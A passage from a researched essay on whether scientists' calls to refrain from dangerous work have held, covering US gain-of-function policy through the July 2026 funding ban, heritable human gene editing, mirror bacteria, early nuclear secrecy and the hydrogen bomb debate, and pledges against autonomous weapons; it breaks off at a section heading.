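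Outsiders could not easily check those decisions. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *High Risk Research* (2026) that NIH supported about 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving agents covered by separate rules on "dual-use" research (work that others could misuse). Many of these probably fell outside the panel's remit, but HHS published little about how it decided which ones did. GAO had recommended in January 2023 that HHS develop a standard for "reasonably anticipated", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Improved Oversight of Pathogen Research*. HHS had not done so by December 2025.

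The most disputed case, an NIH-funded project at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China, never reached the panel. Researchers gave a bat coronavirus surface proteins from other coronaviruses, and the altered viruses could infect human cells. Critics argued that the 2014 pause and the 2017 framework should both have applied. Others replied that the original virus could already infect human cells, so the researchers had not made it more transmissible. NIH concluded that neither policy covered the work. The two sides agreed about what the researchers had done but disagreed about whether it counted as a gain of function, so a clearer report of the experiment could not have settled the dispute.

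### How dangerous is it, and how useful?

The best-known estimates of the accident risk differ by a factor of millions. In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) multiplied the rate at which workers in American high-containment laboratories had caught infections by the chance that one infected worker would set off an outbreak that nobody could contain. They estimated a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic for each year that one laboratory works with a virulent, transmissible flu virus. They thought such a pandemic might kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people. At the higher probability, the expected toll is 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory per year.

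Fouchier (2015) replied in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* that average infection rates did not apply to his laboratory, which had extra safeguards. He calculated that an accident there would lead to spread among people less than once in 33 billion years.

Neither figure deserves much confidence. Lipsitch and Inglesby relied on a handful of recorded infections in laboratories that handled various pathogens, and nobody knows how well a virus adapted to ferrets would spread in humans. Fouchier's figure is tiny because he multiplied many small probabilities, which is sound only if the safeguards fail independently. A single mistake that defeats several of them at once would matter far more than any risk he included. Better records would help, but the Congressional Research Service notes that no single repository collects reports of laboratory incidents and that institutions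 have different reporting duties.

The benefits are about as hard to determine. Supporters say the experiments reveal which mutations would let an animal virus spread among people, so that health officials can watch for them and prepare vaccines early. Between 2024 and December 2025, for example, the United States confirmed 41 human cases of H5N1 linked to dairy herds, and researchers were examining the strain for changes that might help it spread between people. The ferret studies identified some of the types of mutation to look for. Opponents answer that a mutation found in a laboratory may never arise in nature, and that drug and vaccine developers respond to threats that do arise there.

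Seven of the eight experts GAO asked said that gain-of-function research had advanced knowledge of pathogens, although one of them called the advances only incremental. The eight split evenly on whether it had helped lead to vaccines and treatments. One supporter said that the research had let scientists quickly generate the COVID-19 virus in cell culture to test a vaccine. An opponent said that the experiments had no practical benefit. Eight selected experts cannot represent a whole profession, but the articles GAO reviewed were divided in a similar way. Some counted any knowledge that later informs a vaccine as a contribution, while others counted only research that developers used directly.

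The experts agreed much more about the risks, and seven of the eight accepted that the work carries some. None of the literature definitively tied an illness or outbreak to gain-of-function research, but one expert said it had caused the COVID-19 pandemic "beyond a reasonable doubt".

### How COVID-19 changed the argument

Before 2020, these arguments were mostly among specialists. The pandemic gave the public a reason to care, and the NIH-funded work in Wuhan gave critics a specific case. Nobody has established where the virus came from. In December 2024, a House subcommittee's report concluded that it had probably emerged through a laboratory or research accident, while the minority members wrote that a natural origin and an accident both remained plausible.

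At first, the pandemic led officials to revise the existing system. The biosecurity advisory board proposed extending reviews beyond pathogens with high death rates, because COVID-19 had done enormous damage despite its low death rate, as Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported. A compromise briefly seemed possible in May 2024, when the White House issued a new policy that combined the rules for dual-use research and enhanced pathogens. It replaced the vague term "gain of function" with "pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential". The policy was narrower than an earlier proposal, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Lipsitch, who had criticized the government's approach for years, gave the policy an A minus and called it clearer and more specific than the old guidance. But Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that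 he was disappointed that the public would not get detailed information about the risky work.

The policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025, but never did. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) recounts that on May 5 President Trump signed an executive order telling officials to revise or replace it. He also ordered agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. The new director of NIH, Jay Bhattacharya, and the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had both asserted that such research created the COVID-19 virus.

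Their belief about the pandemic's origin explains the timing better than any new finding about the experiments. The unresolved scientific dispute also made the order easier to issue, because experts had never agreed on how much risk was too much or which experiments counted as gain-of-function, so a ban contradicted no accepted standard. The 2017 framework had also let NIH decide which of its own projects deserved scrutiny, and people who blamed NIH-funded research for the pandemic were unlikely to trust the agency to make that decision.

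The suspension went badly even by its supporters' standards. Two days after the order, NIH stopped accepting applications for the research it covered, and in July 2025 it suspended 40 existing projects. Britschgi reports that many of these involved bacteria and fungi that posed little risk to the public, and almost none involved viruses. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University and a leading opponent of the research, accused NIH's virology staff of nullifying the order by failing to report dangerous projects. The uneven results might instead have come from the order's wording, which several experts had called vague and overly broad, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, where even Lipsitch supported the order only cautiously. The replacement policy, due by early September 2025, arrived more than ten months late.

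### What the July 2026 policy forbids

The United States Government (2026) dated its *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* July 20 and released it eight days later. It forbids federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if the work could also have significant negative consequences for society. The outcomes are:

1. making a biological agent more harmful, which a footnote extends to creating mirror organisms;
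2. disrupting immunity or vaccination against it;
3. making it resistant to treatments or preventive measures, or harder to detect;
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disperse;
5. changing which hosts or tissues it can infect;
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
7. recreating an extinct or eradicated agent.

Earlier policies relied partly on lists of pathogens. This policy applies to any biological agent, including those that harm only crops or livestock, and is based on what the experiment might do.

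Research that "could potentially" produce one of the outcomes can still get funding after an independent review. The lead scientist must first state in writing whether a proposal falls into either category. If it may, a committee at the scientist's institution helps weigh the risks and benefits and draw up a plan, which must change the experiments to exclude all the forbidden work. A single national body then reviews the case and makes a recommendation to the funding agency, normally within 90 days. It may also audit up to a quarter of the statements in which scientists said their work raised no concern. This answers the complaint that NIH alone chose which projects to refer.

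A scientist or institution that breaks the rules can immediately lose current federal funding and be barred from federal life sciences funding for up to five years. One researcher's violation may count as the institution's. If a project unexpectedly turns into research the rules forbid, the scientist must stop and notify the funding agency within 24 hours.

ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) defends the policy as a single clear standard that replaces several subjective ones. ASM (2026), formerly the American Society for Microbiology, supports strong oversight but disputes that the standard is clear. It objects that the definitions are too broad, that the line between "dangerous" and "potential" research is ambiguous, and that banning swaths of research would leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

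The text supports the second objection. The policy bans experiments with a "substantial risk" of a listed outcome and requires review for those with a "non-trivial likelihood," but it puts no number on either. Its definition of dangerous research also depends on the consequences for society, which, according to a footnote, officials should weigh against any contribution to medical countermeasures. Two reasonable reviewers could therefore classify the same experiment differently. With five years of funding at stake, a cautious university may drop work that the review body would have allowed.

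Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, reported doubts about the policy from both sides. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, thought it was meant to discourage all infectious disease research. Lipsitch, who had wanted tighter rules since the bird flu experiments, said officials could implement it in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive".

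### What the ban leaves out, and where it stands

The ban works only through federal funding. Universities that receive it must report their privately funded gain-of-function work every year but may still do that work. Institutions with no federal funding are "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar oversight and warned that failing to do so may count against them if they apply for funding later. This gap is large because an estimated quarter of US research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector. According to the policy, stopping all such research would require a new law. The U.S. Senate's *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), which a committee has sent to the full chamber, would create an independent board with the power to block projects, but it too would review only federal funding.

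Purely computational work is also exempt for now, unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person that the government has listed as a concern. A scientist may use software to design a more dangerous virus and has to follow the policy only when proposing to make it. The White House science office will convene officials to monitor how artificial intelligence is changing biology. Other governments can also continue to fund the experiments, and the policy can only encourage them to stop.

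Little of the new system was visible by early December 2026. ASPR was still saying only that a federally funded research center would run the review body and that details would follow, and it had posted no reviews. The policy had given agencies 90 days to create the review body and 120 days to publish guidance, which made mid-November the target for the policy to take effect, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. NIH has meanwhile proposed replacing its recombinant DNA guidelines with a biosafety policy for all biohazards.

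The delay matters most to the scientists whose projects NIH suspended in 2025. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says the suspension will end once agencies have issued their guidance and the review mechanisms exist. The scientists can do nothing to meet those conditions, and officials can prolong the suspension by not finishing the rules.

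## Have the calls against gene-edited babies and mirror bacteria held?

Researchers called for nobody to make gene-edited babies or mirror bacteria before anyone had done so, whereas the argument over making bird flu more transmissible began when laboratories were already doing it. In 2018 a Chinese scientist, He Jiankui, made gene-edited babies despite the calls. Nobody is close to making mirror bacteria, and the scientists who once hoped to make them appear to have given up.

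### What makes an edit heritable

Most gene editing alters somatic cells, which play no part in reproduction, so the patient's children don't inherit the changes. Casgevy, a sickle cell treatment that US regulators approved in 2023, works this way. An edit is heritable if it reaches eggs, sperm or the embryonic cells that produce them. A scientist who edits a one-cell embryo may change every cell of the future child, including the reproductive cells, and the child can then pass the change on.

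CRISPR, the best-known editing tool, cuts DNA at a chosen point and relies on the cell to repair the break, ideally by copying a corrected sequence. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) describes several ways this can go wrong. CRISPR may cut in the wrong place, or the cell may botch the repair. CRISPR may also edit only some of an embryo's cells, which makes the embryo a mosaic. A clinic can safely remove only a few cells for testing, so a good result does not show that the rest of the embryo is healthy.

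### Two appeals in 2015

Two groups published appeals a week apart in March 2015. In *Nature*, the gene therapy executive Edward Lanphier and four colleagues asked scientists not to edit the DNA of human reproductive cells, even in the laboratory. *Bioethical issues in genome editing by CRISPR-Cas9 technology* cites their appeal for the concerns that people might use the technique for changes with no medical purpose and that it is unclear who could consent on behalf of a future child. In *Science*, a second group discouraged only clinical use and supported continued research. It included David Baltimore and Paul Berg, who had helped organize Asilomar, and Jennifer Doudna, one of CRISPR's inventors.

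The call to stop laboratory work failed almost at once. Within weeks, Chinese scientists reported trying to edit human embryos, though only defective ones that could not develop. By September 2016, a Swedish scientist, Fredrik Lanner, had edited at least a dozen healthy embryos for research, according to MPR News' *Breaking taboo, Swedish scientist seeks to edit DNA of healthy human embryos* (2016).

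The narrower request did better. In December 2015 the US national academies, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Britain's Royal Society held a summit in Washington. Its organizers did not object to laboratory research, but they said it would be "irresponsible" to create gene-edited children until the safety problems had been solved and society broadly agreed on the proposed use. Genetic Literacy Project's *International CRISPR summit ends in human genome editing slow down* (2015) included a prediction that scientists in most or all countries would accept the academies' moral authority, as they had accepted the restraints of 1975.

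The comparison with 1974 was too hopeful. CRISPR was cheap and spread quickly. A researcher who wanted to use it on embryos needed little from the people who had signed the appeals, whereas microbiologists in 1974 had needed more from the people who signed theirs.

### He Jiankui's announcement

In November 2018, just before a second summit in Hong Kong, He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited. He had altered the CCR5 gene to try to make the girls resistant to HIV, which their father carried. A Chinese court later convicted him of illegal medical practice, sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, then about $430,000. The court also revealed that a third edited baby had been born, according to Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses*.

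Baltimore called the episode "a failure of self-regulation by the scientific community". The 2015 summit had stated its conditions and He plainly had not met them, so NASW's *Heritable consequences* goes too far in objecting that scientists condemned him for crossing a line that nobody had explicitly drawn. But the line was less clear than the condemnation implied. China forbade the practice only through guidelines, which are harder to enforce than laws. A 2017 report from the US academies had also tentatively supported heritable editing under certain conditions. *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?* reviewed ethics statements and found that few other groups went that far.

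The summit's organizers responded that the risks were still too great for clinical trials, but that it was time to define a "rigorous, responsible translational pathway" toward them.

### The moratorium proposal of 2019

Lander and colleagues wanted something firmer. Their eighteen signatories included Berg and two of CRISPR's main developers, Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang. They suggested that five years "might be appropriate" for the initial period without clinical use, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Top CRISPR researchers want global moratorium on heritable gene editing* (2019). They wanted each nation to pledge voluntarily, without a treaty, to block clinical use unless it met the conditions. This would take the decision away from individual scientists.

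Critics quoted in BioNews' *Call for temporary ban on heritable genome editing in humans* doubted that a moratorium would have deterred He, who had acted secretly and against a clear scientific consensus. They were probably right about He, but their objection is weaker against pledges by governments, which, unlike scientific societies, can inspect clinics and prosecute people. Doudna also criticized the proposed moratorium, although she had signed the 2015 appeal in *Science*.

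The US academies and the Royal Society instead led a commission to set scientific and ethical standards for heritable editing. In its 2020 report, the commission found it "difficult to envision" how anyone could check that every cell of an embryo had been edited properly. Opponents of the technology thought that even writing such standards conceded too much. In *Heritable Human Genome Editing Is Not Inevitable*, Dickenson, Hasson and Darnovsky (2020) argued that the old consensus against heritable changes had collapsed and that experts were now mostly drawing up a roadmap for making them. No global moratorium followed, though a third summit in 2023 again concluded that nobody had shown the technique to be safe and effective.

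### What the law forbids

Many countries had banned heritable editing before any of these appeals. *International regulatory landscape and integration of corrective genome editing* (2014) reports that thirteen of fourteen countries that allowed research on human embryonic stem cells prohibited heritable editing. *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* covers 39 countries, of which 25 banned it by law, four banned it by guidelines, nine had ambiguous rules and one was classed as restrictive. A larger 2020 survey by Françoise Baylis, who signed the 2019 call, and her colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited it, five of them with exceptions, and that none of the 96 explicitly permitted it.

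In the United States, nobody can legally start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, because a rider of about 100 words in federal spending bills prevents the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from considering any trial that involves one. The rider lapses unless Congress renews it each year, as it has for about a decade. Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and society at Arizona State University, told Undark that the rider has "held a line".

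Patents are a second barrier. The Broad Institute, which licenses important CRISPR technologies, forbids its licensees to use them for heritable editing. A company that depends on those tools could therefore face a lawsuit even if Congress dropped the rider.

### The companies and the ten-year call

Startups began to test these limits in 2025. That May, the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, which Lanphier had chaired when he wrote his appeal, joined two scientific societies in asking for a ten-year global moratorium. One of the societies, ISCT, cited weak evidence of safety, few medical uses as other therapies advance, and no worldwide ethical agreement (ISCT, 2025). The three organizations represent people who develop somatic treatments. The moratorium would have little effect on most of their members, and a scandal over edited babies could hurt them, though this doesn't make their reasons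 wrong. The organizations repeated the call in November, after further reports about the companies.

The medical case for editing embryos is weak. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can already screen their embryos and choose a healthy one. Editing would help only if every embryo would inherit the disease, for example because both parents have two faulty copies of the same gene. A 2019 analysis of 19 disorders, cited by Undark, estimated that this applies to fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States. The need may be greater in sub-Saharan Africa, where perhaps thousands of couples are certain to pass on sickle cell disease.

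With so few patients, some entrepreneurs are interested in enhancement. Bootstrap Bio, a Californian startup, advertises a future in which more people have "smart genes", although experts doubt that editing could raise intelligence much, because so many genes affect it. One of its founders has discussed running gene-editing trials on adults in Próspera, a lightly regulated economic zone in Honduras.

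Two other companies say they want to prevent serious disease. Preventive, which launched with nearly $30 million, says its work is still preclinical, and it has looked at the United Arab Emirates as a possible site. Cathy Tie founded Origin Genomics in March 2026, after her previous company, Manhattan Genomics, closed in a dispute between its founders. Origin promises to work only in the United States and under independent ethical review. But Tie has pointed to state "Right to Try" laws, which let some patients use unapproved treatments, as a way around the federal prohibition, according to *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*, by the Center for Genetics and Society, which opposes heritable editing. In late September 2026, Origin was still testing its methods on cells (Stein, 2026, *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is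 safe*). None of these companies has announced a pregnancy.

Academic research has meanwhile moved closer to clinical use. In June 2026 Dieter Egli's group at Columbia University reported editing human embryos with base editing, a newer method that swaps single letters of DNA without cutting both strands. The embryos had few unwanted changes, but most were mosaics. Embryos survived only when the researchers delivered the editing machinery as a protein; when the researchers used RNA, development stopped. Egli called clinical use premature. Alexis Komor, a gene-editing researcher at the University of California, San Diego, said the work may have broken a "gentleman's agreement" among US academic laboratories. The work did not violate the 2019 call, which exempted laboratory research. The stem cell biologist Paul Knoepfler responded with another call for a temporary moratorium on heritable editing.

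### Did one breach show that the norm had failed?

Researchers' appeals against creating gene-edited babies did not prevent the births of three such children, and He Jiankui's colleagues did not stop him in time. Scientific disapproval was less effective in 2018 than it had been in 1974.

The reaction to He Jiankui is good evidence that the rule against gene-edited babies had force even though he broke it. Scientists condemned him at home and abroad, and his own government imprisoned him. Nobody else is publicly known to have produced a baby from an edited embryo. Companies with money and a strong interest in going first describe their work as preclinical, promise ethical review and look for legal loopholes. They evidently expect open defiance to harm them.

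It is harder to say how much of this restraint comes from the appeals. National bans came first, mosaicism remains unsolved, and few couples need the procedure. The appeals probably helped keep the US rider in place and made He's conduct easier to condemn, but that effect is modest. The reaction to He's work was also mixed. Krishanu Saha, a biomedical engineer at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, told Scientific American that some people took the girls' apparent health to show that embryo editing is safe.

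A single violation of the call against gene-edited babies was survivable because edited genes spread only from parent to child. If the warnings about mirror bacteria are right, a single release might cause a catastrophe.

### Why reversed molecules could be dangerous

Many biological molecules are chiral, or "handed". Such a molecule and its mirror image have the same atoms in the same order but, like left and right hands, cannot be laid exactly over each other. All known life builds its DNA from "right-handed" units and its proteins from "left-handed" ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse all of these. Somebody would have to build one, because evolution could not produce it from existing life without reversing everything at once.

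With suitable food, a mirror bacterium would grow just as well as the natural strain it copied. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) argues that the danger comes from the bacterium's encounters with other organisms. Immune systems recognize invaders largely through molecules that fit together. Immune cells normally cut foreign proteins into pieces and display them, which helps start antibody production. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted this cutting and did not reliably trigger antibodies.

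Ordinary bacteria often enter the body through small breaks in the skin or gut, and the immune system clears them. Mirror bacteria might multiply instead. Because they would not need to be adapted to a particular host, they might infect an unusually wide range of animals and plants. Outside the body, the viruses that attack bacteria could not infect them, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest them.

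Food is the most obvious limit on the spread of mirror bacteria, since many nutrients are handed, meaning that they differ from their mirror images. But common bacteria such as *E. coli* can live on nutrients that have no handedness, which exist in many environments and inside potential hosts. Genetic engineers could also give a mirror strain the ability to consume ordinary glucose.

Scientists could make a mirror bacterium dependent on a chemical found only in the laboratory, much as the Asilomar participants proposed using weakened hosts. Adamala and colleagues reject this solution because, even if the safeguard worked perfectly, somebody who obtained the bacterium could remove it with comparatively simple engineering. Mirror antibiotics might protect some patients, but nobody could treat whole ecosystems.

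### The authors who gave up their own goal

The warning about mirror bacteria appeared in *Science* in December 2024, alongside a technical report of about 300 pages. It had 38 authors, two of them Nobel laureates. Most of the authors had at first doubted that mirror bacteria posed a major risk, and some had hoped to create them. The European Union, the United States and China had all funded projects on mirror life, some as recently as 2019, according to *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026).

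Two of the researchers who had called for mirror bacteria not to be built later wrote in Think Global Health that, to the best of their knowledge, all research aimed at creating them had stopped. They could not rule out secret work, but the call was more believable because some of the researchers making it had given up their own goal of creating such bacteria.

Their request was also stricter than the 1974 letter's. They asked that nobody create mirror organisms "unless compelling evidence emerges" that these would not be extraordinarily dangerous, so the burden of proof falls on anyone who wants to build one. They asked funders to refuse such projects and proposed blocking the creation of a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins, both late steps toward a mirror cell. They also suggested monitoring purchases of mirror DNA components. They wanted no new limits on most other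 research with mirror molecules.

Not everyone takes the threat seriously. One expert consulted for *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) was not worried at all because nobody had come close to making a mirror organism. That is an argument about timing, and Adamala and colleagues agree that the organism is far off. Richard Robinson, a materials scientist at Cornell University, made the better point that nobody knows whether mirror bacteria would be stable or competitive outside controlled conditions. Adamala and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is uncertain and propose testing how mirror molecules interact with immune systems, which would reduce the uncertainty without building the organism.

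### From a warning to a funding rule

After the February 2025 meeting at Asilomar, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that mirror life should not be created unless research convincingly showed it would not pose severe risks. Researchers and a new nonprofit, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, then planned conferences in Paris, Manchester and Singapore. In March 2026 the United Nations' scientific advisory board warned that the ability to create mirror life was growing, since laboratories had already built mirror enzymes that copy mirror genetic material.

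The firmest commitment from a funder came in July 2026, when the US government included the creation of mirror organisms in its ban on funding dangerous gain-of-function research. This was nineteen months after the *Science* paper, whereas the dispute over bird flu experiments had lasted almost fifteen years.

Even for federally funded work, the rule covers less than the researchers wanted, because it does not mention mirror genomes or full sets of mirror proteins. Officials could still refuse to fund work on these if they judged that it carried a substantial risk of producing a mirror organism, but they would have to decide case by case.

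### Was agreement easy because little was at stake?

Scientists agree not to build mirror bacteria largely because they give up very little by doing so. The bacteria might one day manufacture useful mirror molecules, but chemists can make those in other ways. No patients are waiting for the bacteria, and no company has announced plans to sell them.

The long lead time also helps, since the authors estimate that building a mirror bacterium would take another 10 to 30 years. James Smith, who directs the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, told 80,000 Hours that people put the cost at $500 million to $1 billion. A project of that size would probably need a government or a very rich backer, so a few funders could block it by declining to pay. By contrast, Preventive's cofounder once estimated that editing an embryo could cost as little as a few thousand dollars.

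But neither explanation accounts for the authors who gave up a goal of their own. The severity of the danger seems to have persuaded them. Agreement may also have been easier because nobody could expect to gain from winning a race to build an organism that might infect its makers.

Researchers already find it harder to agree on the steps that lead up to a mirror cell. Mirror proteins are attractive as drugs because they last longer in the body than natural ones and seem less likely to provoke an immune reaction. Other biologists want to build an ordinary cell from nonliving parts, and their methods might later work for a mirror cell. In late 2025 the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund warned that research of this kind could inadvertently make mirror life possible much sooner. A company trying to make mirror drugs cheaply might need some of the same components as someone trying to build a mirror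 bacterium, and would have a financial reason to oppose limits on them.

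## Do refusals work when armies want the technology?

Scientists lost little by giving up mirror bacteria because nobody was racing to build them. Military technology is harder to refuse because a government may believe that its enemy is already building it, and the government can replace or punish people who say no. Researchers have still tried to hold back work on the atomic bomb, the hydrogen bomb and autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human approval.

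### Szilard's request for silence

In December 1938, chemists in Berlin split the uranium nucleus, a process called fission. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Europe for New York, worried that fission might power a bomb. A neutron that hits a uranium nucleus can split it, and if the split releases more than one new neutron, those can split further nuclei in a chain reaction. The crucial question was therefore how many neutrons were released, which several laboratories could measure within weeks.

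On February 2, 1939, Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival group in Paris, to suggest that physicists might have to keep such results to themselves. In March, Szilard and Enrico Fermi, working in separate teams at Columbia University, found the extra neutrons. They sent their papers to the journal *Physical Review* but asked it to delay printing them. Joliot's group had already published the same finding in *Nature*. When a colleague of Szilard's cabled Paris at the end of the month to propose that everyone hold back publication, the group replied that the idea was reasonable but too late, because the American press had already heard about related work. *Physical Review* then printed the Columbia papers. In April the French published an estimate of 3.5 neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, which is still high enough to allow a chain reaction.

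*Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, blames "credit-hungry physicists" for the failure. Credit did matter, but Joliot also had the practical objection that his silence would be useless unless every other capable laboratory kept silent too, and he had evidence that one had not.

Szilard next proposed that physicists submit their papers as usual, so that journals could record who deserved credit, and that editors hold back the dangerous ones until it was safe to print them. The plan had no means of enforcement and worked poorly at first. In June 1940 *Physical Review* published the discovery of element 93, which pointed the way to plutonium, and British physicists protested. That summer the physicist Gregory Breit got American journals to send papers on fission to a committee before printing them. One paper from May 1940, on how ordinary uranium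 might be turned into bomb material, stayed out of print until 1946.

The second plan did better than the first partly because papers had to go through the journals, which could hold them back. It also helped that war had begun and that many of the Americans and British involved wanted the same side to win.

### Did the silence hinder Germany?

The main argument that the secrecy worked concerns graphite. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. In the spring of 1940, measurements at Columbia showed that very pure graphite would probably work. Fermi thought it absurd to keep this secret, but Szilard and the head of the physics department persuaded him to. In Germany, Walther Bothe also measured graphite and concluded in early 1941 that it absorbed too many neutrons, most likely because his sample was impure.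 The German project relied instead on heavy water, which came mainly from a single plant in Norway that the Allies sabotaged and bombed. According to this argument, Bothe would have looked for his mistake if Fermi's figure had been published.

Historians have raised two doubts. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, identified the impurities in the graphite in 1941 and told the army. Mark Walker, a historian of the German project, argues that officials then chose heavy water because they expected purified graphite to cost too much. The army also decided in early 1942 that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, so it never paid for an industrial effort like the American one. Good graphite might have given Germany a working reactor, but not the factories needed for a bomb. The effect on Germany's chances of building a bomb was probably small.

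By the time the silence took hold, the basic idea had also spread. According to Aidinoff and Kaiser's *We've Been Here Before*, scientists in at least five countries had recognized that fission might make a weapon and had approached officials by around the start of the war. Germany held a secret meeting on the subject and banned uranium exports in April 1939. The French paper of that month had helped alert German physicists, so a pact in March might have gained a little time.

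Withholding results hides their content, but specialists can notice that researchers in their field have stopped publishing. Igor Kurchatov and other Soviet physicists saw that papers on fission had largely disappeared from *Physical Review*. They took this as confirmation that a bomb was possible and pressed their government harder to act.

Szilard wanted scientists to limit only what they published. In August 1939 he helped write the letter, signed by Albert Einstein, that warned President Roosevelt about atomic bombs. Once the Manhattan Project took over the American work in 1942, the army made secrecy compulsory. The secrecy continued after the war, when a new law made whole categories of nuclear information secret from the moment anyone produced them. The Soviet Union still tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, with help from its spies.

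### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

That test led American officials to consider a far more powerful weapon. In a hydrogen bomb, or "Super", a fission explosion sets off the fusion of light atoms, and designers can make the explosion almost as large as they like. The Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee, a panel of scientists and engineers chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, whether to begin an all-out effort to build one.

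At the end of October 1949, all eight members present at a meeting of the Atomic Energy Commission's General Advisory Committee advised against developing the hydrogen bomb, though they thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of success within five years. The ninth member, Glenn Seaborg, was abroad and had written that he could not conclude that the country should hold back.

Six of the eight, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, thought the United States should never build the Super. They warned that it might become "a weapon of genocide", because any use of it would kill huge numbers of civilians. They argued that American restraint would set an example and put some limit on war. If the Soviet Union built a Super anyway and used it, they thought the large American stock of atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate.

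Fermi and Isidor Rabi, writing separately, called the hydrogen bomb "an evil thing considered in any light", but they tied American restraint to an international pledge not to develop it. The government could therefore reconsider if other countries refused to join or broke their word. The pledge would need no inspectors, because building the bomb would require a test that other countries could probably detect from a distance.

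The committee's advice was secret, so it was not strictly a public call to refrain. But its members had better access to power than most scientists who make such calls, and three of the five commissioners agreed with them. Their opponents were the military chiefs, influential members of Congress and physicists such as Edward Teller, who had wanted to build the Super for years. On January 31, 1950, President Truman met his three senior advisers on the question for about seven minutes. He asked whether the Russians could do it. They said yes, and he ordered the work to continue.

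The advice had held for three months, during which nobody had to give up anything. The scientists also could not stop the project by refusing to join it. Hans Bethe, one of the country's leading theorists, had turned down Teller's invitation, but he worked on the bomb after the Korean War began. In 1951 Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a workable design, which Oppenheimer later described as "technically so sweet" that nobody could argue against it. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a bomb that used some fusion in August 1953 and a full two-stage one in November 1955. At a security hearing in 1954, Oppenheimer's accusers used his opposition to the hydrogen bomb against him, and he lost his clearance.

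Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have gone ahead even if the United States had held back, because it would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. Herbert York, the first director of the American weapons laboratory at Livermore, argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that the United States could safely have waited. He thought that even if the Soviets had tested first, the Americans could have caught up before the new bombs changed the balance of power. Both men may be right. The committee probably could not have prevented the hydrogen bomb, but following its advice might have been less dangerous for the United States than Truman feared.

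### Pledges against autonomous weapons

AI researchers tried to act earlier. In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, which thousands of them eventually signed, calling for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". It excluded remotely piloted drones whose targets people choose. Its main argument was that these weapons, unlike nuclear bombs, need no rare materials. The signatories warned that if one major power developed them, others would follow, and mass production would make them "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", available to terrorists and dictators.

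The 2015 letter asked governments to act, whereas signatories of the institute's July 2018 pledge promised that they themselves would not take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons. More than 160 organizations, including Google DeepMind, and about 2,400 individuals signed at the start. Few of them made weapons, so most gave up little by signing. The pledge also included no way to check whether anyone kept it.

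Governments had started to discuss autonomous weapons in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member countries. It works by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. In the United Nations General Assembly, where no country has a veto, a resolution to hold further consultations on these weapons passed by 166 votes to 3 in December 2024.

The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had set 2026 as the deadline for a binding agreement. That November, Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries proposed opening formal negotiations, but Russia blocked them, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026). Activists also blamed the United States (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). The conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 and did not commit to binding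 rules. The UN's disarmament chief called this a significant achievement, but Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, complained that states were content "to just talk about the issue, for the 14th year".

Activists say armed drones that can strike targets independently have already appeared in some conflicts, though not in large numbers. The letters shouldn't be credited with this limited use, because armies also have military reasons for caution. A weapon that misidentifies its targets can kill their own soldiers. In Ukraine, however, jamming has given both sides a reason to want drones that can finish an attack without a radio link.

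### A university's assurance and Google's contract

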